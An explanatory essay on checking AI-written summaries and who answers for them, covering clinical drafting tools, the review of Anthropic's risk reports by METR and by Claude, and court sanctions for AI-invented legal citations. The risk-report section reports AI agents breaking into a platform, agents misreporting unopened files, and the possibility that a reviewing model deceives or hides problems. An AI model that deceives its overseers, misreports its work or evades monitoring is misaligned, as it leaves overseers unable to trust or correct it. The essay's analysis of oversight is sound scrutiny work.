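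In everyday use, clinicians leave most AI-drafted replies to patients unused. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York, who used 19.4% of the drafts. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, so some of the unused drafts may have been unnecessary. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, also found low use in real clinics, and clinicians edited nearly all the drafts they used.

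Reviewers can edit a draft heavily and still miss errors. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists drafts' tone and length among clinicians' concerns, and both are easier to notice than a missing question. Shryock, in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, describes a Dartmouth study of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors, in which AI drafts often skipped follow-up questions. A doctor can shorten such a draft and correct every sentence without realising that it should have asked, for example, how long the patient's pain had lasted.

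### When a summary helps

Summaries are still worth using, because nobody can read every document behind every decision, and the realistic alternative is often a rushed skim of the original. The doctors who rated the summaries of phone calls praised them for leaving out details the receiving hospital didn't need.

Summaries written by people have gaps too. In the comparison of AI and clinician summaries, raters preferred the AI's overall in 25 of 70 cases, often because it left out less. O'Kane and colleagues say that, in general, AI omits less but invents more and includes more unnecessary detail.

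A summary is most useful when it helps a reviewer decide what to open. The manager can use the line about a 20% fall in repair costs to decide what to check next, but treating it as evidence that costs will fall is risky. For the same reason, a summary is safer for someone who already knows the material. Axios describes a Yale study in which AI-written notes often omitted details such as how long symptoms had lasted. First-year medical students who wrote their own notes first, then used the AI-written ones to revise them, generally maintained the quality of their notes.

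A fixed list of headings can make omissions visible. Asgari and colleagues got better notes when they instructed the AI to always record whether the patient had drug allergies, and to mark a condition's status as "unknown" when nobody had mentioned it. Compared with an earlier version, major omissions fell from 24 to 10 over 25 notes, and major inventions fell from 4 to 1. The researchers changed several instructions at once, so the headings may not account for all of the improvement. The same principle would work for the depot. If every summary had to include a line on site risks, the director would see either the flood risk or "none reported", and could ask someone to check.

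Numbers are safer when software copies them directly. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes an AI system at a group of hospitals in Taiwan that sometimes invented an average body temperature when preparing nurses' handover notes. The developers tightened the instructions and required nurses to confirm each note, but still considered the risk unacceptable. They stopped using AI for vital signs and displayed the recorded values instead. Software could likewise copy the repair bill in the depot summary straight from the accounts.

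It also helps to summarise the original instead of another summary. Asgari and colleagues had the AI extract a list of facts from each transcript and then write the note from that list. Compared with writing the note directly from the transcript, this raised major inventions from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47. An executive summary that an AI system writes from its own section summaries could have the same problem.

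A reviewer who has no time to open the sources might find some of the omissions by comparing summaries from two different AI systems. In the test by Anderson and colleagues, only 4.3% of the key facts were missing or wrong in all five scribes' notes, while 59.9% were right in some notes and missing or wrong in others. A reviewer comparing two of those notes would often see a fact in one that was absent from the other, and would then know what to look for in the recording. Both systems could still make the same mistake, however.

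## How AI companies' safety reports are checked

Readers of an AI company's safety report usually can't open its sources either. In a risk report, a company sets out how its AI systems could contribute to a catastrophe, what it does to prevent this, and how much risk it thinks remains. The published version summarises test results, staff surveys and security arrangements, most of which the company doesn't release. An outsider therefore has little more evidence than the director who had the executive summary of the depot report.

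Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* covered four risks: sabotage by AI models inside the organisations that use them, AI systems that automate research and development, the use of AI to make known chemical and biological weapons, and the use of AI to make novel ones. Anthropic rated the risk from novel weapons as low and the other three as very low. A system card describes one model at its release, but in a risk report Anthropic assesses all its models together, including some that only its own staff can use.

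### Who approves a risk report

Anthropic sets the rules for its own safety reports in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework whose version 3.4 took effect in July. Staff specialists assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues comment on gaps and weak methods. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for the company's plans. They receive the report and the comments, but the procedure doesn't require them to look at the underlying evidence.

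The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors, normally receive the report after this approval. Both must also approve it if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway.

OpenAI divides the work somewhat differently. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards, then makes a recommendation that the company's leadership accepts or rejects. A board committee oversees the decision. At both companies, executives usually make the final decision.

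Anthropic's policy gives different readers different versions of a report:

| Reader | What they receive |
|---|---|
| At least 200 employees | The full report |
| Other staff with regular clearance | The report with minimal redactions |
| The board and the trust | The report, the internal comments and the executives' decision |
| Outside reviewers, if there are any | The report, with redactions only for legal reasons |
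| The public | A redacted version, with a notice of each redaction and usually a brief reason |

Even the full report only describes the evidence. Anthropic expects to spend "some time" answering outside reviewers' questions, but it doesn't promise in the policy to give them the test results or survey answers behind a statement.

An outside review is compulsory only if a report's redactions prevent outsiders from judging Anthropic's conclusions and the company has also concluded that a model in the report could replace its researchers or has dramatically accelerated AI progress. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request a review of any report, and it must approve the reviewers. It had not requested one for the August report, which the blogger thezvi noted with some regret in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic can also invite reviewers voluntarily, and it did so for parts of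 both reports.

Approval of a safety report doesn't guarantee that anyone has compared its summary with its contents. In June 2026 Anthropic corrected the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, because the executive summary gave the alignment risk as "low" and the section it summarised gave it as "very low". Any reader could have caught that error by comparing two pages. In April the company had removed a quotation from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview because the words came from a different model, which only someone with access to the original conversation could have caught.

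### METR's review of the February report

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, began reviewing the February report's section on automated research on 6 March 2026. Anthropic had concluded that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of the relevant tests that they no longer showed its limits, so Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

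Anthropic reported that none of the 16 participants believed the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains how Anthropic arrived at that result. Five of the 16 had first answered differently. Anthropic followed up with them and concluded that they had either been thinking of another threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", yet counted the missing answer as a no. In METR's more accurate version, one participant had not directly answered, and the other 15, after the follow-up, put the chance that the model met the threshold below 50%.

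"Below 50%" was also the lowest answer available. An employee who thought the chance was 45% had to choose the same option as one who thought it was 1%, so even a unanimous result would have been compatible with a large risk. METR had other objections to the survey, and it could not have discovered all of them from published documents:

| What METR found | Where the evidence was |
|---|---|
| Only 16 people took part | Published |
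| Five of them first gave a different answer | Published, in the model's system card |
| One of the five never directly answered | Private correspondence |
| The lowest option covered every chance below 50% | Unpublished survey questions |
| The title and headings may have encouraged reassuring answers | Unpublished survey questions |
| The survey asked about "modest" improvements, a word the report left out | Unpublished survey questions |
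| AI could speed up research dangerously without fully automating it | The published argument |

Anthropic had sent METR an unpublished supplement with the survey questions, details of the follow-up, some results of its monitoring for faster AI research, and an internal review of the report. METR also used material from its earlier *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, for which it had read an unredacted report and asked the company more than two dozen questions. But METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations and couldn't check the messages themselves. It found no reason in the summaries to think that anyone had put strong pressure on the five employees.

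METR agreed that the risk was very low but judged the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. With that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. Its own tests of the model persuaded it, along with the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field of research. The executives who approved the report in February could not have known what months of public use would show, and they reached the right conclusion on weaker grounds than METR had in April.

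METR wrote two versions of its review, one of the report as it stood and one that assumed Anthropic would make certain corrections. METR recommends reading the original version, which includes the miscount as a significant issue in its summary. The summary of the corrected version contains no complaint about how Anthropic presented its evidence, and the missing answer appears only in a footnote and an appendix. Someone who read only that summary could easily miss the most concrete error METR found.

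### What outside reviewers may see and publish

Anthropic had the right to veto that review or redact sensitive passages, but did neither. It had the same rights over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a lighter review of the August report. The three METR reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, so they could judge its argument but had no survey forms or correspondence where they might have found something like the missing answer.

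The terms changed in October, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company gave six METR staff equipment and desks and can no longer veto their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

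Redactions can be extensive. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help competitors. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can't check the removed evidence, but they can at least rely on the judgment of an organisation that has less reason than Anthropic to find the risk low.

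In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This threshold appears to be the policy's test of whether AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, which Anthropic had decided had not yet happened. The same test is one of those used to determine whether an outside review is compulsory, so a company that applies it to itself can be wrong about whether it needs a reviewer.

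Timing limits what these reviews can change. Anthropic published a 2025 pilot report together with reviews by METR and an internal team. But METR's reviews of the 14 August 2026 report came out on 20 October and 5 November, well after the executives had approved the report. Anthropic's policy allows this, although the company says it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report.

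Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it isn't a meaningful check, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or are relatives, partners or housemates of its staff, but it doesn't bar friends. METR's willingness to publish unwelcome findings is some evidence of independence. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR can publish a disagreement but can't stop a release.

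METR also examined the behaviour and reasoning of OpenAI's agents after they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. This kind of investigation starts from what the models did rather than from the company's argument in a risk report, so it can find things the company hadn't thought to write about.

### The check on 133 million exchanges

Anthropic found such an omission in its own February report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the account the company gave in August. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors test and rate Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging that would have alerted a reviewer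 to this traffic.

To look for misuse, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 screen every message people sent in those exchanges. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Many came from red-teaming, in which people try to get harmful answers out of a model so the company can fix the problem.

| Origin of the flagged transcripts | Flagged | Reported as read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None |
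| Red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | 62 |

(In the table, the 30 are assumed to have come from the flagged red-teaming transcripts.) Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in what they read, though a few conversations could have served harmful or harmless purposes.

This is good evidence about the 62 transcripts and some evidence about how often the screening model raised false alarms. It can't show how often the model missed a dangerous conversation, because staff would not have seen the ones it missed. The Next Web's account doesn't mention anyone reading transcripts that the model had not flagged. The model also seems to have screened only what people wrote, so it could have missed an innocent-looking question that received a dangerous answer.

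A random sample of unflagged transcripts would almost certainly miss a few dangerous ones among millions. The red-teaming exercises offer a better test because participants asked for harmful help on purpose, so Anthropic could count how many of their attempts the model had failed to flag.

Anthropic has run tests of this kind on a different system, which monitors how its models behave inside the company. Automated filters pick out suspicious transcripts, and staff read about 50 a week. According to thezvi, the second filter cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems. Even a careful reader may therefore see very few of the transcripts that matter.

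Real misuse would also have been easiest to hide in the red-teaming transcripts. Anthropic acknowledged that one of its contractors could probably have hired a malicious person, for example as a red-teamer. Such a person's requests would have looked like part of the job. If five of the 378 flagged transcripts had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all five about two times in three.

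Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It also thought other similar problems were now more likely to exist, and changed its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low. To find the gap, somebody had to start from a list of the places where the models were running and check whether each one had filters. Checking the February report's statements against their sources could not have revealed it, because Anthropic had not considered the contractor platforms at all.

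Casar, a member of the US Congress, has raised the same issue about another of Anthropic's searches, in which the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three security incidents. Casar's office asked in a letter which period, models and types of test the runs covered, and whether those three incidents were the only ones.

### Claude's review of its maker's report

Anthropic also asked one of the models covered by its August *Risk Report* (2026) to review the draft. According to The Next Web, a copy of Claude Mythos 5 had access to internal Slack channels, documents and code. Its task was to judge whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes. The report includes the review in its section on misalignment, which means models acting against their developers' intentions.

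Claude began by pointing out its conflict of interest, then called the section candid and largely faithful. It also made three criticisms:

- One part was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. A model that has already seen a test may pass it without being safe.
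- Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about its models' alignment. Claude thought the company could have published a version without the sensitive details.

The review also showed that senior people had disagreed about whether to raise the risk rating. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that, with more time, it would have been worth addressing the reassuring passage and the data failures in more detail. It published the report anyway, with the incident still redacted.

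The best argument for such a review is that Claude could search Anthropic's records directly, without any secrets leaving the company. METR depended on what Anthropic sent, and needed more than seven weeks to review the February report. Anthropic could also repeat Claude's review on every draft, while there is still time to make changes. In this case, Claude found weaknesses that a reader of the published text would not have found, and Anthropic published them.

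The section under review is about whether Claude models might deceive people or undermine safety work, and a model that did so could also distort its review. Anthropic's policy warns that AI systems may eventually be able to manipulate the evidence used to assess them. The company also trained the reviewer, wrote its instructions and decided what to publish. Claude may share Anthropic's blind spots. A model from another developer would have less of a conflict of interest, but Anthropic would have to reveal its secrets to a competitor's system.

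It's also hard to know how thorough the review was. Smyth and colleagues found that AI agents often left files unopened without telling the user, so Claude may not have read the important company records even though it had access to them. Readers would need a log of its searches to find out.

Claude's criticisms are more useful than its praise because they are easier to verify. If it reports that a data safeguard failed, an employee can check the incident records, even if Claude is biased. Somebody would have to repeat most of the search to confirm that the section is "largely faithful". A model that was hiding a serious problem might also mention a few smaller ones to seem honest. Anthropic therefore has good reason to use these reviews to find possible problems for people to check, but much less reason to treat a favourable review as evidence of safety.

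### The agreement to hire outside auditors

More companies may soon have outsiders examine their safety work. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that, according to a White House statement on 3 December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Anthropic describes the original pledge as a promise to partner with independent external "auditors or evaluators", which could cover very different kinds of work.

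A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against accounting rules and follows standards on what counts as evidence. The minimum standards for AI companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the companies are due to hire their auditors. Even with those standards, an auditor might confirm only that a company followed its own procedures. Under Anthropic's policy, this is a separate task. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company kept to the policy's main procedures, without judging whether its conclusions about risk were right.

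The agreement as announced also leaves open what the auditors may see, whether they can publish without the company's consent, who can dismiss them, and what happens if they disagree with the company. Anthropic already works with METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, so it may need to change very little. But another company could apparently meet the deadline by hiring a firm that only checks whether its safety report is plausible and never asks for the survey forms.

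## Who answers when a professional signs AI-produced work

When the manager at the consultancy signs the depot report, she takes responsibility for statements she didn't write. Most professions have long worked this way. A senior engineer who seals drawings prepared by junior staff is accountable for them, as is an audit partner who signs an opinion based on a team's work. The best evidence of how this rule applies to AI-produced work comes from legal cases, because courts have punished many lawyers for filing invented citations and have published their reasons.

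### Why delegation doesn't move the duty

In US federal courts, a lawyer has to sign every motion and brief. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the signature certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, the lawyer believes the legal arguments have a basis in law and the factual claims have evidence behind them. It doesn't guarantee that everything is right, so a lawyer who read every case and misjudged a difficult point would usually avoid sanctions.

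The US Supreme Court explained in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989) why the signer can't leave this responsibility to a colleague. By signing, a lawyer tells the court that they have applied their own judgment to the document, which is false if they relied on a trusted partner instead, even if the partner did good work. Holding the signer responsible is also practical, because a court can fine a lawyer or refer them for discipline but can't do either to an AI system.

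English judges follow the same principle. The High Court ruled on two cases together in *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025). In the first, a homeless man's claim against a London council, a barrister had cited five cases that didn't exist. In the second, a solicitor had relied on his own client's legal research, and 18 of the cases cited didn't exist. The judges said that lawyers must check research against authoritative sources whether they used AI themselves or relied on someone who had, just as they would check a trainee's work.

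The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), which is advice and not binding law, allows more flexibility outside court. How much a lawyer has to verify depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts may not need to read them all if the lawyer has checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set against the contracts and found them accurate. This is a sensible way to sort contracts, as long as the smaller set includes some difficult ones. The opinion tells lawyers to review the analysis and citations in any court document before filing it.

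A New Mexico lawyer skipped both kinds of check in an appeal against a murder conviction. According to Olaque's *New Mexico Supreme Court finds attorney in contempt of court* (2026), he "assumed" that ChatGPT would produce a "bulletproof summary of proceedings", and he didn't compare the summary with the trial transcript. His brief included testimony from four witnesses who did not exist and false testimony attributed to three real people. Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026) reports that the court held him in contempt, fined him $5,000 and referred him to the state's disciplinary board. He admitted that he had not told his client about the errors.

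Lawyers can't satisfy the duty by having a second AI system do the checking. In the California case *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a lawyer used ChatGPT to improve his brief, then ran it through Claude, Gemini and Grok. The Daily Journal reports that 21 fake quotations still reached the court, which fined him $10,000. The court's objection was about who does the checking, so improvements in AI checkers since then don't resolve it. According to The Habitat Group, the court said that lawyers may not delegate the role to "AI, computers, robots, or any other form of technology". Reason's *AI-Generated Briefing Must Be Cite-Checked by Lawyer, Not Just a Paralegal* (2026) covers the same limit on delegation to human assistants.

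### How courts divide blame within a legal team

In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), one lawyer did the research with ChatGPT, and a colleague signed the filing because the first lawyer was not licensed to appear in that federal court. The colleague had read the draft for style but had not opened the cases, at least six of which did not exist. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions, the judge ordered both lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them. He punished them largely because, after their opponent questioned the cases, they stood by them and submitted copies that ChatGPT had also invented.

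In more recent rulings, courts have decided separately whether lawyers broke the rules and what penalty each should face. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) found that all five lawyers for the company Lexos had broken Rule 11 by signing filings with invented or misrepresented authorities. It imposed no further sanctions on one lawyer and punished the other four according to their roles.

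Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a judge in Delaware did much the same with three lawyers. One was local counsel, a lawyer based near the court who handles a case there with colleagues from elsewhere. He said he had received the filing at the last minute, but took responsibility for its errors. The judge found that all three had broken the rules and fined only the other two. This seems fair, since the local counsel had little time to check the filing but could have refused to put his name to it.

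Rule 11 also makes a law firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations, except in unusual circumstances. State courts have their own rules, and two recent decisions reached different results. In June 2026 a New York appeal court fined a lawyer $8,000 and his firm $2,500 over fake citations in a trip-and-fall case, according to Mealey's' *AI-Fake Cites Net New York Attorney, Firm $10,500 In Sanctions* (2026).

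In November a Delaware court penalized a lawyer but not his firm in *Leiske v. Kidd*, ordering him to pay $2,500 himself. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the lawyer had cited real decisions but attributed invented quotations to them. When he learned of the problem, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the decisions in place. Brinsa adds that the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees, and that the lawyer chaired its AI subcommittee.

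The English judges looked at supervision more closely. Ritchie (2025), an earlier ruling on the homeless man's claim in *R (Ayinde) v The London Borough of Haringey*, had ordered the barrister and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each. Kingsley Napley's *Judgment handed down in “fake cases” judicial review* (2025) notes that the later hearing considered whether to start contempt proceedings. The judges decided that the barrister's conduct was serious enough to justify them, but did not start them, partly because she was very junior and there were unanswered questions about how her chambers had trained her and assigned her work. They referred her and the law centre's solicitor to their regulators, and warned that in future they would ask whether heads of chambers and managing partners had met their responsibilities.

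### When the lawyer had checked, or denied using AI

*JMOR Properties, LLC v. Artist Alley Townhomes, LLC*, a 2026 decision by Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal, concerns the lawyer mentioned earlier whose uncorrected AI draft reached the court. He said he had verified every citation, as he normally does, but then made his final edits in the wrong version.

The court didn't decide whether this was true, because even if it was, it would not have excused him. He had a duty to verify the citations in the petition he filed, and he had not done so.

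The judges also read the version that he said he had meant to file. The petition asked them to review a type of order that they have no power to review in this way, as Florida courts had settled by 1979. The judges listed seven decisions establishing this, and that version cited none of them. Checking every citation the AI produced would not have led him to these decisions. The judges treated his failure to find them as a breach of the duty of competence and referred him to the Florida Bar. He proposed to confirm in future that he is filing the right draft, but that would not have helped him find the decisions he had missed.

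In *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December 2026, a Nebraska lawyer acknowledged that two cases in her brief for a criminal appeal did not exist. She couldn't explain how they got there, but said nobody had used generative AI to write that part. As Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) explains, the state's Supreme Court never established where the citations came from. The court repeated that lawyers must verify their authorities whether or not they use AI, and referred her for discipline.

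The Nebraska Supreme Court had taken the same position in March in *Prososki v. Regan*, a divorce case with 57 defective citations. In a passage quoted by Legal AI Governance, it said the duties of candour and competence "remain the same" with or without AI. The lawyer was later suspended. The two clients fared very differently. In *Smith* the court removed only the two citations and the arguments that depended on them, but in *Prososki* it struck out the whole brief and dismissed the client's appeal because of his lawyer's mistakes.

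*Smith* also helps show how courts should word their rules. The federal trial court in Nebraska requires lawyers to certify either that they used no generative AI or that a person verified the brief. A lawyer who sincerely believes that no AI was involved can choose the first option without certifying that anyone checked the brief. The federal appeal court in Denver avoids this problem with a new rule that requires lawyers and people who represent themselves to certify that a human verified all cited authorities and quotations. The court can impose penalties, including dismissal of an appeal, from the start of 2027, according to Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*.

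Courts don't require proof that a false citation affected the result. In the Florida case *Russell v. Mells*, a lawyer suggested her errors were not a great concern because her analysis wasn't necessarily wrong. The court called this "simply unacceptable", according to Rumberger's *Sounding Right, Being Wrong*. Even a fake citation that doesn't affect the result takes time to track down. A New York judge quoted in AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) pointed to the burden on the opposing party and the court, and to possible damage to the reputation of judges whose names appear on invented opinions.

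### How many cases courts have found

Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody relied on material invented by AI, usually a fake citation. He had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. The database also includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but never confirmed. It leaves out mere accusations and does not try to cover every fake citation. Many of the people in it were non-lawyers representing themselves.

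About two-thirds of the cases come from the United States (1,492 of 2,184 in October, according to Vaquill AI), partly because American court records are easier to search. A separate UK tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases that month (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

The number of cases has been falling. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. At that pace the fourth-quarter total would be about 200, although some recent rulings have probably not reached him yet. He largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline, and says there aren't that many cases, all things considered.

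The database can't show how often lawyers file unchecked work, because it includes only what courts noticed and wrote about. It probably misses many filings that cite real cases for points those cases don't support, as in *Leiske*, and such errors may make up a larger share of the total as AI models improve.

### What malpractice law asks of doctors

A doctor who signs an AI-written note also answers for it, but a patient who sues for malpractice generally has to prove that the doctor's care fell below what a reasonably competent doctor would have provided, and that this caused an injury. If a doctor signs a note that calls a moderately narrowed heart valve "severe" and nobody acts on it, the patient has no malpractice claim. A hospital or medical regulator could still take action.

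Doctors also face a harder kind of check than lawyers do. A lawyer can look up a case to see whether it exists, but a radiologist who disagrees with an AI system about a shadow on a scan may have nothing to look up and must make a judgement that could be wrong.

Jurors then assess that judgement already knowing the outcome. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public to imagine a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. In the case of a brain bleed, about 73% sided with the patient when the AI had detected the bleed, 50% when the AI had missed it too, and 56% when the radiologist had used no AI. The difference between the last two groups was small enough to be due to chance. Having an AI system that agreed therefore gave the radiologist little protection,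 while overruling one that was right made people much more likely to side with the patient.

Participants were more lenient when they learned how often the AI made mistakes. In another experiment by the same group, participants were less likely to blame a radiologist who read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result than one who read it only once, with the result available.

Participants in these experiments read short descriptions, heard no expert witnesses and didn't discuss the case with other jurors, so the percentages won't carry over to real trials. But if radiologists expect juries to react this way, they have a reason to follow the AI's alarms even when they think the alarms are false. Some patients would then have unnecessary scans or treatment. People already tend to follow the machine because of automation bias, and fear of a lawsuit could strengthen that tendency.

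### Whether it is fair to blame the signer

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when automated systems fail, people often wrongly blame a human operator who had little control over the failure. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, because the operator takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. Much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' errors, although automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in those conditions.

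Most lawyers who file invented cases don't fit this description. They chose to use the tool, they could have looked up each case in a few minutes, and nobody forced them to sign. Unlike a pilot in a falling aircraft, they could also have asked for more time. Courts also have to consider how their decisions affect other lawyers. If they accepted lack of time as an excuse, firms would have less reason to set aside time for checking.

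The depot manager is a harder case. Suppose she needs ten minutes to find and read the source for each of the report's 40 statements, or 6 hours and 40 minutes in total, and her firm gives her three hours. She can check 18. If she picks them at random, she has only about an 8% chance of opening the sources for all three wrong statements, but her signature will cover all 40.

She could still refuse to sign, or sign with a note listing the 22 statements she didn't check. If she can do either without much risk to her job, it is fair to hold her responsible for suggesting that she had reviewed the whole report. It is less fair if the firm has no place for such a note and would find another manager to sign. The junior barrister in *Ayinde* was between these two situations. She could have looked up her five cases, but the judges also wanted to know who had given her the work.

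Even with enough time, a conscientious signer will miss some errors. In Skitka's experiments, telling people to verify the automated aid made no measurable difference. Punishing a signer for never opening the sources makes sense because that is a choice, but it makes less sense to punish someone who opened the right document and overlooked a subtle problem. The "reasonable inquiry" standard in Rule 11 allows for that distinction.

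### What the employer and the supplier still owe

Employers generally have to pay for harm that their employees negligently cause at work, so an injured patient will often sue the hospital as well as the doctor. But employers can't take on an employee's professional discipline. Even if a court lets a firm pay a lawyer's fine, the lawyer still has to serve any suspension.

Employers also decide how practical checking is. In *Mata*, the lawyers said their firm's limited research subscription made it difficult to find federal cases. That didn't excuse them, but a better subscription would have made the check much easier. In its opinion, the American Bar Association tells law firm managers to set clear policies on AI and train their staff. Both steps are worthwhile, but a firm that tells staff to verify everything without giving them enough time can use its written policy to blame them for any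 errors they miss. Courts could counter this by asking about deadlines and workloads as well as training records.

The supplier of the tool is usually in the best position to measure and reduce its errors. In a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), legal research tools that draw on real databases still produced invented or wrong material 17% to 33% of the time. Current tools are probably better, but a customer can't tell by how much unless the supplier or an independent tester publishes test results. But the supplier often doesn't know whether a customer is drafting a court brief or something less serious, and the customer does.

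Contracts usually leave most of the risk with the customer. In their standard terms, suppliers tend to warn that the output may be wrong, tell the customer to check it, and limit the damages they will pay. Promises to cover a customer's legal costs typically apply to copyright claims, not to claims about accuracy. A large customer may be able to negotiate better terms, such as published error rates or a higher limit on damages, but a small law firm usually has to accept the standard terms or use another product.

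Such terms bind only the parties to the contract. A lawyer might recover some money from a supplier but can't use the contract to avoid a court sanction, and a patient who never agreed to the terms can still sue. In the European Union, a new product liability law covers software, including AI systems, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People injured by a defective product can hold the supplier liable without proving negligence, and the supplier can't remove that liability by contract. The law covers harm such as injury and damage to private property, but not purely financial losses. A city in the EU that replaced a depot because of a wrong repair bill would therefore have to rely mainly on its contract with the consultancy. That contract might entitle it to little more than a refund like the one Deloitte gave in Australia.

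## Directors and executives who decide from summaries

A lawyer who signs a brief can't excuse an invented case by explaining that a trusted colleague wrote it. Company directors, the people who sit on a company's board, can often rely on colleagues in just this way. (The city's transport director is a public official, so company law doesn't govern the depot decision.)

A board might meet once a month to decide on acquisitions, borrowing, accounts and safety. Many of its members are non-executive directors, who take no part in running the company. They can't check the invoices behind every figure, and few sensible people would join a board if the law blamed them for every staff mistake. Australian courts therefore let directors rely on managers' information and advice "without verification", as Bell (2026) explains in *Corporate responsibility and directors’ duties in the era of Artificial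 Intelligence*. Directors lose that permission if they know of facts that make the reliance unreasonable, or would know of them if they took ordinary care.

### The reliance defence in Delaware and Australia

Some legislatures have also written a reliance defence into company law. Two well-known versions are section 141(e) of the General Corporation Law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, and section 189 of Australia's Corporations Act.

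| Element | Delaware, section 141(e) | Australia, section 189 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Members of the board and its committees | Directors |
| What they can rely on | The company's records, and information, opinions, reports or statements presented to the company | Information, or professional or expert advice |
| Who can supply it | Officers, employees, board committees, and other people with relevant expertise | Employees, professional advisers, experts, other directors and officers, and committees on which the director did not serve |
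| Why the director can trust the supplier | For outside experts, a reasonable belief that the matter is within their competence, and reasonable care in choosing them | Reasonable grounds to believe that an employee is reliable and competent, or that an adviser has the right expertise; for directors, officers and committees, the matter must be within their authority |
| State of mind | Good faith | Good faith |
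| The director's own work | None stated | An independent assessment of the information |
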